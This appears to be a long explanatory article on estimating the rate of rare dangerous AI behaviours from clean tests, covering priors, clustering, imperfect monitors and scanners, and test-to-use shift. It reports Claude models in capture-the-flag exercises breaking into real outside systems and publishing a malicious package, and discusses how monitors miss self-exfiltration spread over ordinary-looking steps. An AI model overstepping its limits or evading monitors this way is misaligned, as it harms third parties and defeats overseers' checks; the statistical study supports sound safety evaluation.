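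AI testers can make the same mistake with an automated monitor. Suppose a monitor has checked 10,000 harmless episodes without a false alarm and then flags a possible self-exfiltration. Suppose also that real attempts occur once in 100,000 episodes and that the monitor catches all of them. If the tester uses the upper bound of 3 in 10,000 for the false-alarm rate, the alarm has about a 3% chance of being real. With the uniform prior's mean of 1 in 10,000, the chance is about 9%. A tester who chose the upper bound to be cautious would therefore be more likely to dismiss a real attempt.

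Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, also want a best estimate instead of a worst case. They suggest estimating the probability of an event as 2/(5n) after n clean trials, and as the observed frequency once an event has occurred. The 2/(5n) formula approximates the estimate that minimises the largest expected error. For 10,000 clean episodes it gives 0.4 in 10,000, close to the mean under the Jeffreys prior.

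They apply it to a hospital that changed its treatment of sepsis. Nationally, about 1% of the sepsis deaths in an audit were avoidable, and the hospital then had no preventable deaths in a study of 50 patients. The formula gives a risk of 0.8%, which they read as an improvement, while the rule of three allows up to 6%. But if the risk were still 1%, the hospital would have had about a 60% chance of seeing no preventable deaths. The formula is a reasonable way to get a single estimate, and it is useful when an analyst has to combine several risks, because multiplying several worst-case estimates gives a far too pessimistic result. It shouldn't be used to decide whether one procedure, or one AI model, is safer than another.

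### Giving "never" its own probability

None of the usable priors discussed so far can support the claim that a model would never do something. The uniform and Jeffreys priors spread probability smoothly over a continuous range, so any single rate, including exactly zero, has a probability of zero, and no amount of clean testing can raise that probability. An analyst who thinks the behaviour may be impossible has to give p = 0 some of the prior probability and spread the rest over the other rates.

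Etz and Wagenmakers trace this idea to three papers by Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys, published between 1919 and 1923, on how evidence can support a general law. Haldane worked out an early numerical example in 1932. Two plant genes usually lie on different chromosomes, and then they separate in exactly half of the offspring. Haldane gave a rate of exactly one half a prior probability of 11/12. After 160 separations in 400 seedlings, that probability fell to about 3%.

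Suppose that a tester gives even odds to "never" and "sometimes" and then sees 10,000 clean episodes. If the behaviour never occurs, the chance of this result is 1. If it sometimes occurs, the chance is the average of (1 − p)^N over the rates the tester considers possible. With B for that average, the posterior probability of "never" is

1/(1 + B)

The result depends on how likely each possible rate is if the behaviour "sometimes" occurs. If the rate is uniformly distributed from 0 to 1, B is 1/(N + 1), or about 1 in 10,000, and the probability of "never" rises from 0.5 to 0.9999. If the rate is instead log-uniform between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10, so that each factor of ten is equally likely, B is about 0.54 and the probability of "never" rises only to about 0.65.

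| Clean episodes | Probability of "never", uniform alternative | Probability of "never", log-uniform alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 0.9999 | 0.65 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999999 | 0.80 |

The two alternatives differ in how much probability they give to rates that the test could easily miss. The uniform one puts 99.99% of its probability on rates above 1 in 10,000, and half of it on models that misbehave in most episodes. Ten thousand clean episodes rule out nearly all of these rates, so "never" comes out ahead because the alternative gave so little probability to lower ones. The log-uniform alternative spreads its probability evenly over seven factors of ten, four of them below 1 in 10,000, where a clean test is to be expected. Extending the lower end of its range to 1 in a trillion reduces the probability of "never" from 0.65 to about 0.59, and no test could show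 which lower end is right.

Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, warn about the uniform alternative. It looks pessimistic before the test because it implies that faulty software fails half the time on average, but that assumption makes a clean record far too reassuring. They recommend that the assessor state only the probability that the software has no faults, then assume the failure rate that gives the worst prediction. This rate lies between the extremes, because a high rate would have caused failures in the test and a very low one would rarely cause them later.

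If an analyst gives even odds to "never" and then sees 10,000 clean episodes, the chance that the next 10,000 are also clean is at least about 83%, whatever the analyst believes about the nonzero rates. The chance is lowest when all the remaining prior probability is on a rate of about 0.9 in 10,000. It is 97% with the log-uniform alternative and 99.995% with the uniform one. The 83% minimum applies only to a future run as long as the test. For much longer use, the minimum falls towards the analyst's 50% prior probability of "never".

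That 50% needs its own justification. Strigini and Povyakalo are considering fairly simple safety software, for which an engineer can offer a proof or a detailed inspection. *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, also concerns software simple enough to be "possibly perfect", meaning that it never fails in a specific operating environment. But a language model gives almost every possible next token some probability, so a rate of exactly zero is hard to defend for any behaviour it can produce. A developer could more plausibly claim that the rate is too low to matter, and Strigini and Povyakalo allow for this by moving the probability placed on zero to some tiny rate.

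A single confirmed occurrence reduces the probability that the behaviour never occurs to zero. Strigini and Povyakalo see this as an advantage, because engineers who find a design fault in a supposedly faultless product usually withdraw their earlier argument.

### How far a clean test can move belief

A tester can also separate the evidence from the prior by comparing two specific rates. The likelihood ratio does this, as in sequential testing, but here the worrying rate, p₁, goes on top and the acceptable rate, p₀, below. For a zero count in N episodes the ratio is

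((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))^N

Multiplying the prior odds of the worrying rate by this ratio gives the posterior odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio of 0.1 reduces them to a tenth.

Kaur uses this ratio to define an "evidential ceiling", the largest factor by which one result from a fixed testing budget can change the odds. The most reassuring result a benchmark can give is a zero count, so the ratio for a zero count sets the ceiling on reassurance. Rescoring or summarising the same answers cannot raise it. With 520 prompts, a worrying rate of 0.1% and an acceptable rate of 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely would, after a zero count, lower their probability for the worrying rate from 50% to about 44%.

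Setting the ratio equal to a target τ and solving for N gives approximately

N = −ln(τ)/(p₁ − p₀)

The table gives Kaur's sample sizes, with the acceptable rate always half the worrying one.

| Reduction in the odds of the worrying rate | Worrying rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| By a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
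| By a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

A benchmark of 520 prompts is therefore large enough to reduce the odds of a 1% rate tenfold, but far too small to do so for rates of 1 in 1,000 or lower. Kaur assumes that a laboratory could feasibly run at most 100,000 prompts. With that many prompts, a zero count cannot even halve the odds of a worrying rate if that rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. For rarer behaviours, Kaur advises laboratories to rely on other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks.

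How large a reduction the tester needs depends on what mistakes cost. Let L be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of delaying a safe one. Releasing is the better choice once the posterior odds that the model is unsafe are at most 1/L. The test must therefore bring the ratio down to

τ = 1/(L × prior odds)

If an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a needless delay and the prior odds are even, τ is 0.01, and the last row of the table applies. The required N grows slowly with L. At a worrying rate of 1 in 1,000, raising L from 100 to a million only triples the number of prompts, from about 9,200 to 27,600. The prior odds can matter more. A developer that starts with odds of 1 to 100 that its model is unsafe has τ = 1 and needs no testing. A regulator who starts from even odds would require 9,204 prompts for the same model.

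Kaur sets the acceptable rate at half the worrying one because 50% is the reduction most often claimed in safety reports. That makes sense for comparing a model with its predecessor, but a developer that would refuse to release a model at 1 in 1,000 would be unlikely to accept 1 in 2,000. The next table shows how the ratio for the same 520 clean prompts depends on the two rates chosen.

| Worrying rate | Acceptable rate | Likelihood ratio |
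|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.77 |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.63 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 0.59 |
| 1% | 0.05% | 0.007 |

Setting the acceptable rate to zero lowers the ratio only to 0.59 and cuts the required sample sizes by at most half, so Kaur's conclusion that 520 prompts provide little evidence about a rate of 1 in 1,000 still holds. If the worrying rate is raised to 1%, the same test provides strong evidence. A report that a clean benchmark "reduced the odds tenfold" is therefore meaningless unless it gives both the acceptable and the worrying rate.

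The choice has a bigger effect on Kaur's comparison between a clean test and a test with one harmful answer. For 520 prompts, Kaur finds that the clean result carries more evidence than the single harmful answer only when the worrying rate is above about 0.13%. At a worrying rate of 1%, the clean result has 1.4 times the weight, measured on a logarithmic scale. But both results then favour the safer hypothesis, because a 1% rate would produce about five harmful answers in 520 prompts, so even one is fewer than expected. Kaur says this in the body of the paper, but the abstract's claim that a clean result outweighs "a single reproduced failure" could suggest that the two results point in opposite directions.

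At low rates, the single harmful answer can at most double the odds of the worrying rate, because that rate is twice the acceptable one. If the acceptable rate were a tenth of the worrying one, the odds could rise almost tenfold, and if it were zero, one harmful answer would rule it out.

Kaur also extends the ratio to testers who try to provoke the behaviour. p₁ and p₀ then become the chances that a whole attack campaign succeeds against an unsafe model and against a safe one. If these are 90% and 10%, a single failed campaign is as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts with per-prompt rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. If they are 90% and 85%, even five failed campaigns provide less evidence than that one, because the attack succeeds almost as often against safe models as against unsafe ones. To measure p₁, testers need a model that they know to be unsafe. Kaur reports that laboratories often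 build such models but almost never publish how often their attacks succeed against them.

Kaur uses standard formulas and claims no mathematical novelty. The paper's contribution is to calculate, before a test begins, how much evidence a clean result would provide. The figures assume that prompts are independent and resemble real use, but Kaur notes that actual benchmarks satisfy neither assumption well.

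### Are priors too subjective?

One objection is that the answer depends on the analyst's prior, which is a matter of opinion. Two analysts who see no dangerous behaviour in the same 10,000 episodes can report different probabilities for it, and a developer that wants to sell its model has a reason to choose a favourable prior. A frequentist bound doesn't require a prior, and any reader can check it.

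Many analysts respond by using a neutral prior, which works well with plenty of data but badly with a zero count. Kerman's *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions* (2011) shows that the conventional neutral priors pull the estimate towards zero or the middle of the range, most strongly when few events have occurred. Winkler and colleagues find that after ten clean trials, symmetric Beta(*a*, *a*) priors with *a* between 0 and 1 put the posterior's 95th percentile anywhere from nearly zero to 23.8%. They argue that nobody can call the result objective when experts disagree this much about which prior expresses ignorance.

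Tuyl and colleagues defend the uniform prior as the best of the neutral candidates. It is one of only two common ones that agree with the rule of three, which is a good reason to prefer it to Beta(0, 0). But it isn't believable for a dangerous behaviour. It implies a 50% chance that the model attempts the behaviour in more than half of all episodes, and few people who test for self-exfiltration believe that beforehand.

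Conservative Bayesian methods are a compromise in which the analyst states only the beliefs that the evidence can justify and assumes the worst about the rest. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show how much difference this makes. They ask how many demands (requests) the software must handle without failure before an assessor can be 99% sure that it will handle the next 46. Under the uniform prior, the answer is 4,602.

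They then keep only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of failure rates, divided at 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000. Within each range, they place the probability wherever it makes the prediction worst, which raises the required number of tests to 46,861. Other boundaries and prediction targets give numbers between about 39,000 and 52,000. An assessor could accept the uniform prior's probabilities for all three ranges and still need roughly ten times as many tests, because most of the reassurance came from how that prior spreads probability within each range, which nobody had evidence for.

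Salako and Muhammad add that no prior is conservative for every purpose. The worst case for one prediction can be optimistic for another, so the analyst has to find the worst case again for each new prediction. The method also supports only weak conclusions when the justified beliefs are weak, which accurately reflects how little the developer knows.

The subjectivity of priors is therefore a reason to state them rather than omit them. Someone who reads a frequentist bound and decides that the model is *probably* safe has used a prior without stating it. The bound remains useful because people with different priors can agree on it. Littlewood and Strigini also found that the two approaches generally agree to within a factor of ten unless the analyst has very strong prior beliefs. A developer can help both kinds of reader by publishing its counts along with the posterior under a few priors.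 If 10,000 episodes without the behaviour make a model acceptable only under the most favourable prior, readers can see that the conclusion depends on that prior and ask the developer to defend it.

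## Dependent episodes and imperfect detectors

The calculations so far treat N clean episodes as N independent trials in which the tester would have noticed every occurrence. Real tests rarely meet either condition. Testers often run the same scenario many times, and they usually use software to check most of the transcripts, which misses some occurrences. Both practices make a zero count look like stronger evidence than it is.

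### Repeating a scenario

Suppose one scenario offers an easy way to tamper with the reward. If the model takes it in one episode, it will probably take it in others too, so the tester learns less from a second episode of that scenario than from an episode of a new one. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how similar episodes from the same scenario are. It is 0 when they are no more alike than episodes from different scenarios, and 1 when either all of a scenario's episodes contain the behaviour or none does.

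A tester who runs m episodes from each scenario can calculate the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing N by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent episodes that would carry as much information. In an example from Kaur, m is 25 and ρ is 0.1, so the design effect is 3.4. Ten thousand episodes would then count as about 2,940 independent ones, and the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.10% instead of 0.03%. Each extra repeat of a scenario also adds less information than the last. At ρ = 0.1, one scenario can never count as more than ten independent episodes by this measure, however often the tester runs it.

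Correlations in real data can be higher than 0.1. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when AI models name individual people in their answers, collected 2,400 answers, an average of 20 per prompt. The correlation within prompts was 0.258, which reduced the effective sample size to 407. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) warns that treating every answer as independent would inflate the effective sample size for one of its measurements more than a hundredfold, so it calculates each statistic first within each prompt and then across prompts.

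A tester can't estimate ρ from a clean test, because the estimate requires some episodes with the behaviour and some without it. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which widen the margin of error when related questions get similar scores. But if every score is zero, the clustered standard error is also zero. The tester has to use a value of ρ estimated from a model that did misbehave, or from a milder behaviour that is easier to observe, and that value may not apply to the case being tested.

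### Why the design effect is only an approximation

The design effect corrects the variance of an average, but that variance alone does not determine the probability of a zero count, where the behaviour appears in no scenario. Kaur therefore calls the effective sample size a first-order heuristic and advises against using it in the Clopper-Pearson formula, which requires a whole number of independent trials.

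A beta-binomial model deals with the clustering directly. It gives each scenario its own occurrence rate, drawn from a Beta(a, b) distribution. Here the distribution describes how scenarios differ, not what an analyst believes. The average rate is a/(a + b), and ρ equals 1/(a + b + 1). The chance that all m episodes from one scenario are clean is

b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + m − 1)/(a + b + m − 1)

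The tester raises this to the power of the number of scenarios and finds the average rate that makes the result 5%. The table compares the answers for 10,000 clean episodes, from 400 scenarios run 25 times each.

| Assumption | Upper bound on the average rate |
|---|---|
| All episodes independent | 0.03% |
| Beta-binomial model, ρ = 0.1 | 0.06% |
| A few scenarios produce the behaviour in 10% of episodes, the rest never do | 0.08% |
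| Design effect, ρ = 0.1 | 0.10% |
| Episodes from the same scenario always agree | 0.75% |

The three middle rows all have a ρ of about 0.1, but their bounds differ by a factor of up to 1.7, so a tester who knew ρ exactly would still need to know how the behaviour is spread across scenarios. Here the design effect gives a conservative bound, and any of the three bounds is much better than one that ignores the clustering. Kaur suggests that laboratories publish the ordinary exact bound on the actual counts alongside one that allows for clustering.

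### More scenarios or more repeats

Suppose a tester runs 100 scenarios 1,000 times each and finds nothing in 100,000 episodes. The rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.003%. But suppose that the behaviour occurs only in one out of every 500 of the scenarios that the model will meet. The chance that the tester's 100 scenarios include none of these is

(1 − 1/500)^100 = 0.82

Running each scenario 1,000 times does not reduce this, because the tester is repeating scenarios in which the behaviour never occurs. If the behaviour always occurs in the affected scenarios, its true rate is 0.2%, nearly 70 times the supposed upper bound.

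The next table divides the same 100,000 episodes in different ways. In the last column, the behaviour occurs in only 1% of episodes even in the affected scenarios.

| Scenarios | Episodes per scenario | Chance of missing it if it occurs every time | Chance of missing it if it occurs 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 82% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 14% | 28% |
| 10,000 | 10 | Almost zero | 15% |
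| 100,000 | 1 | Almost zero | 14% |

For a fixed number of episodes, using a new scenario each time is never worse than repeating scenarios. But writing scenarios takes work, and in this example 10,000 scenarios run ten times each do almost as well as 100,000 run once. If the behaviour occurs every time in the affected scenarios, 1,500 scenarios run once each would have only a 5% chance of missing it, far lower than the chance with the 100,000 episodes in the first row.

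The 0.003% bound is valid for the average rate across the 100 scenarios in the test. It holds even when the behaviour is much more common in some scenarios than in others, because uneven rates make a zero count slightly less likely than equal rates with the same average would. It is a mistake to apply the bound to scenarios outside the test, which is usually what a developer wants to do.

A tester without a good estimate of ρ can count each scenario as one trial, and treat it as an occurrence if any of its episodes contains the behaviour. A hundred clean scenarios then give an upper bound of about 3%. This method is very cautious, but it requires only that the scenarios are independent. Even that can fail, because benchmark authors often generate their prompts from a modest number of templates and paraphrases, as Kaur points out.

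Experts who adapt their attacks as they go create another kind of dependence. If an expert sends a model a hundred messages, each based on the previous reply, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial must start again with a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over. Agents that share a computer system can also influence one another, as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found in the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face.

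### Counting in two Anthropic tests

In the automated audit of Claude Mythos Preview, an investigator model probed Mythos Preview's behaviour in simulated situations, and a judge model scored the results on several dozen scales. The audit used about 1,150 scenario descriptions, most of them handwritten. Anthropic ran each one with two investigators, a version of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview itself, for a total of about 2,300 sessions.

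If some behaviour had appeared in none of them, the upper bound of 0.13% would hold only if all the sessions were independent. If the two sessions from each scenario always agreed, the bound would double to 0.26%, which is the most this kind of clustering can raise it with two sessions per scenario. The right bound would probably lie in between, because Anthropic found Claude Mythos Preview far better than earlier models at drawing out concerning behaviour, so one investigator would sometimes find what the other missed. A later audit, of Claude Sonnet 5.5, used about 4,100 sessions. If those also came in pairs, the bound would be 0.07% if all the sessions were independent and 0.15% if each pair always agreed.

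A session could contain dozens of conversations, since the investigator could rewind and try something else. Counting conversations would make the sample look much larger, but the investigator chose each one in light of the others. The session is therefore the better unit to count.

The variety of the scenarios matters more than the pairing. Anthropic tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview for 24 hours before allowing wide internal use, but did not catch the most concerning behaviours that later emerged. Anthropic said this was partly because many of the worst behaviours are rare, so finding them takes many transcripts, and partly because a small test group could not provide the variety of settings found in ordinary internal use.

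Kaur reads the four harmful cases in the Claude 2 model card as prompts rather than answers, which makes the rate per prompt 1.2%. With five answers sampled per prompt, each of the four prompts could have produced one to five harmful answers, so the rate per answer is between 0.24% and 1.2%. The card reports that about half of the sampled answers were harmful in one of the four cases, which Kaur points out is a verbal description of clustering.

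Unlike the rate per answer, the rate per prompt also depends on how many answers the testers sample for each prompt. A prompt that produces a harmful answer one time in ten has a 10% chance of counting as harmful after one answer and a 41% chance after five. Two laboratories with identical models could therefore report different rates per prompt just because one sampled more answers.

### Occurrences that nobody notices

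Nobody can read 10,000 long transcripts carefully, so testers usually have another AI model scan them and flag anything suspicious. The scanner's sensitivity, s, is the share of true occurrences that it flags. If the behaviour occurs at rate p, the scanner correctly flags an episode with probability s × p. The chance of no such flags in N independent episodes is (1 − sp)^N. Setting this equal to 5%, as in the rule of three, gives sp = 3/N, and therefore

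p = 3/(sN)

With 10,000 episodes and no flags, the upper bound is 0.03% if the scanner catches every occurrence, 0.06% if it catches half and 0.15% if it catches a fifth.

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) uses the same reasoning to plan a search for faults in AI tests, such as tasks whose answers the model can look up. It assumes that human graders would catch 80% of faults and a scanner 50%. To conclude that fewer than 5% of transcripts show a fault, the search would therefore need about 75 transcripts in which people found no fault, or 120 in which the scanner found none.

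Vets have long faced this problem when a country wants to show that its herds are free of a disease. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* explains that absolute proof would require testing every animal with a perfect test, which is impossible. Vets instead calculate the probability of finding no infected animals if the disease were present at a stated level. The formulas in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* allow for tests that miss some infections. Officials use such calculations when a country imports live animals or wants to regain disease-free status after an outbreak.

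The correction also applies when a scanner does find cases. Anthropic reports that its automated monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in less than 0.01% of completions during internal use of Claude Mythos Preview and its earlier versions. If the monitoring caught only half of these attempts, the true rate could be up to 0.02%.

### Estimating a scanner's sensitivity

To measure sensitivity, the tester needs positive controls, which are transcripts known to contain the behaviour. The tester can write them, instruct a model to misbehave, or collect real cases from earlier models, then mix them with ordinary transcripts and count how many of the controls the scanner flags. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a guide to checking such scanners, suggests synthetic examples when real ones are too rare. It also shows why the check is necessary with an example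 in which a simple search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" missed refusals that used other words.

A detector's estimated sensitivity is itself uncertain. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) gives the example of a scanner with an estimated sensitivity of 88%. If the estimate comes from 300 positive cases, the 95% interval runs from about 84% to 91%, but with only 30 cases it widens to 72% to 96%.

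A tester should carry this uncertainty into the upper bound. One simple way is to allow a 2.5% chance of error in the sensitivity and another 2.5% in the count. With 30 positive controls, the tester would use the 72% figure for sensitivity and replace the 3 in the formula with 3.69, as in the two-sided interval. For 10,000 clean episodes, this gives an upper bound of 0.051%, compared with 0.034% if the tester treats the 88% sensitivity as exact.

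Mohl and colleagues calculated that a useful estimate of sensitivity requires about 100 confirmed positive cases. If 10% of transcripts contained a fault, people would have to read about 1,000 to find that many. For a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 episodes, they would have to read about a million. Testers therefore have little choice but to make their own positive controls.

Mohl and colleagues had fewer than 100 cases of each type of fault, so their estimates are rough. The table shows some of these estimates, with the upper bound that each would imply for 10,000 clean episodes. The scanners looked for faulty tests rather than dangerous behaviour, so only the size of the uncertainty is relevant here.

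| Fault and scanner | Estimated sensitivity (95% interval) | Upper bound using the estimate | Upper bound using the low end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task open to guessing, GPT-5.4 | 93% (80–100%) | 0.03% | 0.04% |
| Answer available to the model, GPT-5.4 | 70% (58–84%) | 0.04% | 0.05% |
| Broken tools, GPT-5.4 | 74% (42–100%) | 0.04% | 0.07% |
| Unclear answer format, GPT-5.4 | 25% (13–51%) | 0.12% | 0.23% |
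| Broken tools, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17% (0–46%) | 0.18% | None |

The last row has no upper bound at the low end because a scanner that catches nothing would report zero cases whatever the true rate. This happened to a company that ran an ordering assistant for food and drink. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compared the company's automated quality check with a thorough human review of 100 conversations. The automated check failed none of them, while the reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. If the automated result had been trusted, it would have put the upper bound on the rate of faulty conversations at about 3%.

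In a set of 220 conversations, the AI model that read them wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125. The automated check did not use these notes, and failed a conversation only if the assistant crashed, gave no reply or broke one of a few fixed rules. Testers should therefore run positive controls through the entire process, up to the point where somebody receives a report, because measuring only whether the scanner model recognises the behaviour would have missed this fault.

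Zhang and colleagues also found that errors visible in a single message, such as an invented statistic, were easier to catch than errors a reader could see only by comparing several messages, such as the assistant losing track of an order. Positive controls that testers write themselves are likely to be short and obvious, so a scanner could catch nearly all of them and still miss an attempt at self-exfiltration that a model spreads over hundreds of ordinary-looking steps. The bound of 3/(sN) is valid only if the controls are about as hard to detect as the real behaviour would be.

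### False alarms

Scanners also flag some harmless episodes. A scanner with a false-positive rate of 0.1% will flag about 30 of 30,000 harmless episodes. A tester who counted these flags as real cases would report a rate of 1 in 1,000 for a behaviour that never occurred.

The tester could try to subtract the expected number of false alarms. If φ is the false-positive rate, the share of episodes flagged is f = sp + φ(1 − p). Solving for p gives

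p = (f − φ)/(s − φ)

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, an old formula from medical testing that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to AI judges. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimator becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because the denominator is then close to zero.

The formula works poorly for rare behaviours, even with a good scanner. Suppose the behaviour occurs in 1 of 10,000 episodes and the scanner catches 80% of cases. The expected number of flags in 30,000 episodes rises from 30 to about 32. Chance can easily produce anything from 20 to 41 false alarms, so the tester can't tell from the total whether the behaviour occurred. The tester also doesn't know φ exactly. If the 0.1% estimate comes from ten false alarms in 10,000 harmless episodes, the expected number of false alarms in 30,000 could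 be anywhere from 14 to 55.

Programmes to eliminate diseases face the same difficulty. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints* considers a test for tapeworm infection that wrongly gives 4% of uninfected people a positive result. If officials test 2,500 people and want to be 99% confident that fewer than 1% are infected, they can accept at most 99 positive results. But a region with no infections would produce about 100 on average, so it has only a 49% chance of passing. Testing 7,500 people raises that chance to 93%.

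An AI tester can solve this problem more easily by reading the flagged transcripts. Thirty transcripts are few enough to read, and reading them can show that all 30 flags were mistakes. Mohl and colleagues found that only about 16% of the transcripts GPT-5.4 flagged for broken tools showed that fault. False alarms can also cluster. On a benchmark of hacking tasks, their scanners flagged almost every transcript for access to hidden answers, probably because looking for hidden information was part of the task. A few dozen flags might therefore all come from one scenario that the scanner misclassifies.

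### What reading the flagged transcripts leaves out

Reading the flagged transcripts removes false alarms but doesn't find missed occurrences, which are in the transcripts that nobody reads. If the tester reads all 30 flagged transcripts and finds no real case, the count is zero, but the scanner may have missed some. With a sensitivity of 50%, the upper bound for 30,000 episodes is 0.02%, twice the 0.01% that the rule of three would give. If three of the 30 were real, the best guess would be that the scanner missed about three more, and the upper bound would be 0.052%.

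Reading mostly flagged transcripts can also make a scanner look much better than it is. When Mohl and colleagues checked GPT-5.4's search for unclear answer formats, the scanner had flagged 14 of the 20 real faults in the transcripts they read, an apparent sensitivity of 70%. They had deliberately read a much larger share of the flagged transcripts than of the unflagged ones, so each missed fault they found represented many more in the transcripts they hadn't read. Weighting the results to account for this reduced the estimated sensitivity to 25%.

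For this reason, *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* recommends also reading a sample of unflagged transcripts. This works for fairly common behaviours but not for very rare ones. If a tester reads 300 randomly chosen unflagged transcripts and finds nothing, the scanner could still be missing the behaviour in up to 1% of all unflagged transcripts, which is almost no reassurance in a test meant to rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000.

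Running the same scanner again doesn't help much either. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), models judged each item in a benchmark ten times. Because a model tends to repeat its own mistakes, the ten judgements gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Adding a different model can help more. In Mohl and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4 caught 25% of the unclear answer formats and Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 45%, but together they caught 61%.

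Testers can also make the scanner less selective and have people sort out the extra false alarms. *Seven simple steps* gives the example of flagging every use of the internet to find models that search for the answers. Suppose a broader scanner raises the sensitivity from 50% to 90% and the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 1%. In a test of 30,000 harmless episodes, people would have to read about 300 transcripts instead of 30, and the upper bound would fall from 0.02% to 0.011%. Getting the same improvement with the original scanner would take another 24,000 episodes.

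## When tests differ from real use

Even if every episode is independent and the scanner misses nothing, a zero count only bounds the behaviour's rate in the mix of situations the tester chose, and users bring a different mix. Kaur treats having test inputs that represent real use as a separate requirement from sample size. A larger sample can't make up for unrepresentative inputs.

### Carrying the bound over to use

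We can work out how far a bound from testing applies to real use by dividing the episodes into kinds of situation. Kind i makes up a share tᵢ of the episodes in the test and a share uᵢ of those in use, and the behaviour occurs at rate pᵢ in episodes of that kind. The average rate in the test is the sum of tᵢ × pᵢ over all kinds, and the average rate in use is the sum of uᵢ × pᵢ.

Suppose that no kind of situation is more than c times as common in use as in the test. Then uᵢ is at most c × tᵢ for every kind, so the average rate in use is at most c times the average rate in the test. After a zero count in N episodes, the upper bound for use is therefore

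3c/N

The table applies this to 10,000 clean episodes on programming tasks, with invented shares.

| Situation | Share of test | Share of use | Use divided by test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks | 95% | 80% | 0.84 |
| Tasks that take many hours | 4% | 12% | 3 |
| Tasks that cannot be completed as written | 1% | 8% | 8 |

The largest ratio of a task type's share in use to its share in testing is 8, for impossible tasks, so the upper bound rises from 0.03% to 0.24%. Only 100 test episodes involved impossible tasks, and the absence of the behaviour in 100 episodes can't rule out a rate of 3%. Impossible tasks make up 8% of use, so if the model misbehaves in 3% of them and nowhere else, the behaviour will occur in 3% of 8%, or 0.24%, of episodes in use.

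The tester can lower c by changing the test. With 8,000 ordinary tasks, 1,200 long ones and 800 impossible ones, the test matches use, so c is 1 and the bound returns to 0.03%. A tester with good reason to think that the behaviour occurs only in impossible tasks can get a lower bound by using all 10,000 episodes for those tasks. The rate on them would then be below 0.03%, and the rate over all use would be below 0.0024%. This lower bound may not hold if the behaviour also occurs in the other tasks.

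If the test left out some situations entirely, no value of c is large enough and the formula gives no bound. The tester can conclude only that the missing situations add at most their share of use to the rate. If they make up 0.1% of use, they could produce the behaviour in up to 1,000 of every million episodes, however many clean episodes of other kinds the tester adds. In practice nobody knows that share, because a tester who had thought of these situations would probably have tested them.

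The formula also assumes that pᵢ is the same in the test as in use, and whether this holds depends on how the tester divides up the situations. With a broad kind such as "programming tasks", c is easy to keep small, but the tasks in the test may differ from those in use in a way that affects the model's behaviour. With narrower kinds, the assumption is more likely to hold, but more kinds go untested. Ideally the tester would divide the situations by whatever triggers the behaviour, but people often learn what the trigger is only after they have seen the behaviour.

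### Seven break-ins in 481 million transcripts

The four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026 show how much the choice of situations matters. In each one, a Claude model was working on a capture-the-flag exercise, where it had to break into a target machine and retrieve hidden information. The prompt said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The same outside partner had built all the exercises.

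| Model | Runs | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package, then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's |
| Internal research model | 1 | Lost its target when the machine shut down, then broke into an unrelated system nearby on the network |
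| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Made its own target unreachable, failed to end the task, then broke into an outside system |

The first search, of about 141,000 cybersecurity transcripts, missed the fourth incident, which came to light after staff began gathering transcripts for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial filter for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but nothing else as severe.

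Seven runs in 481 million is about one in 69 million. If the scan caught every case, the upper bound of 2.7 in 100 million calculated earlier holds for the average over this collection. But neither number helps predict how often a model will break into a real system when it has the chance. Anthropic deliberately searched widely, including training tasks, many tests that had nothing to do with cybersecurity, and logs from subagents (models that carry out part of a task for another model). If it had added 481 million more harmless training transcripts, the rate would have halved without any change in the models.

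Other reasonable denominators give very different rates.

| Runs counted | Runs with the behaviour | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All transcripts in the wider search | 7 | 1 in 69 million |
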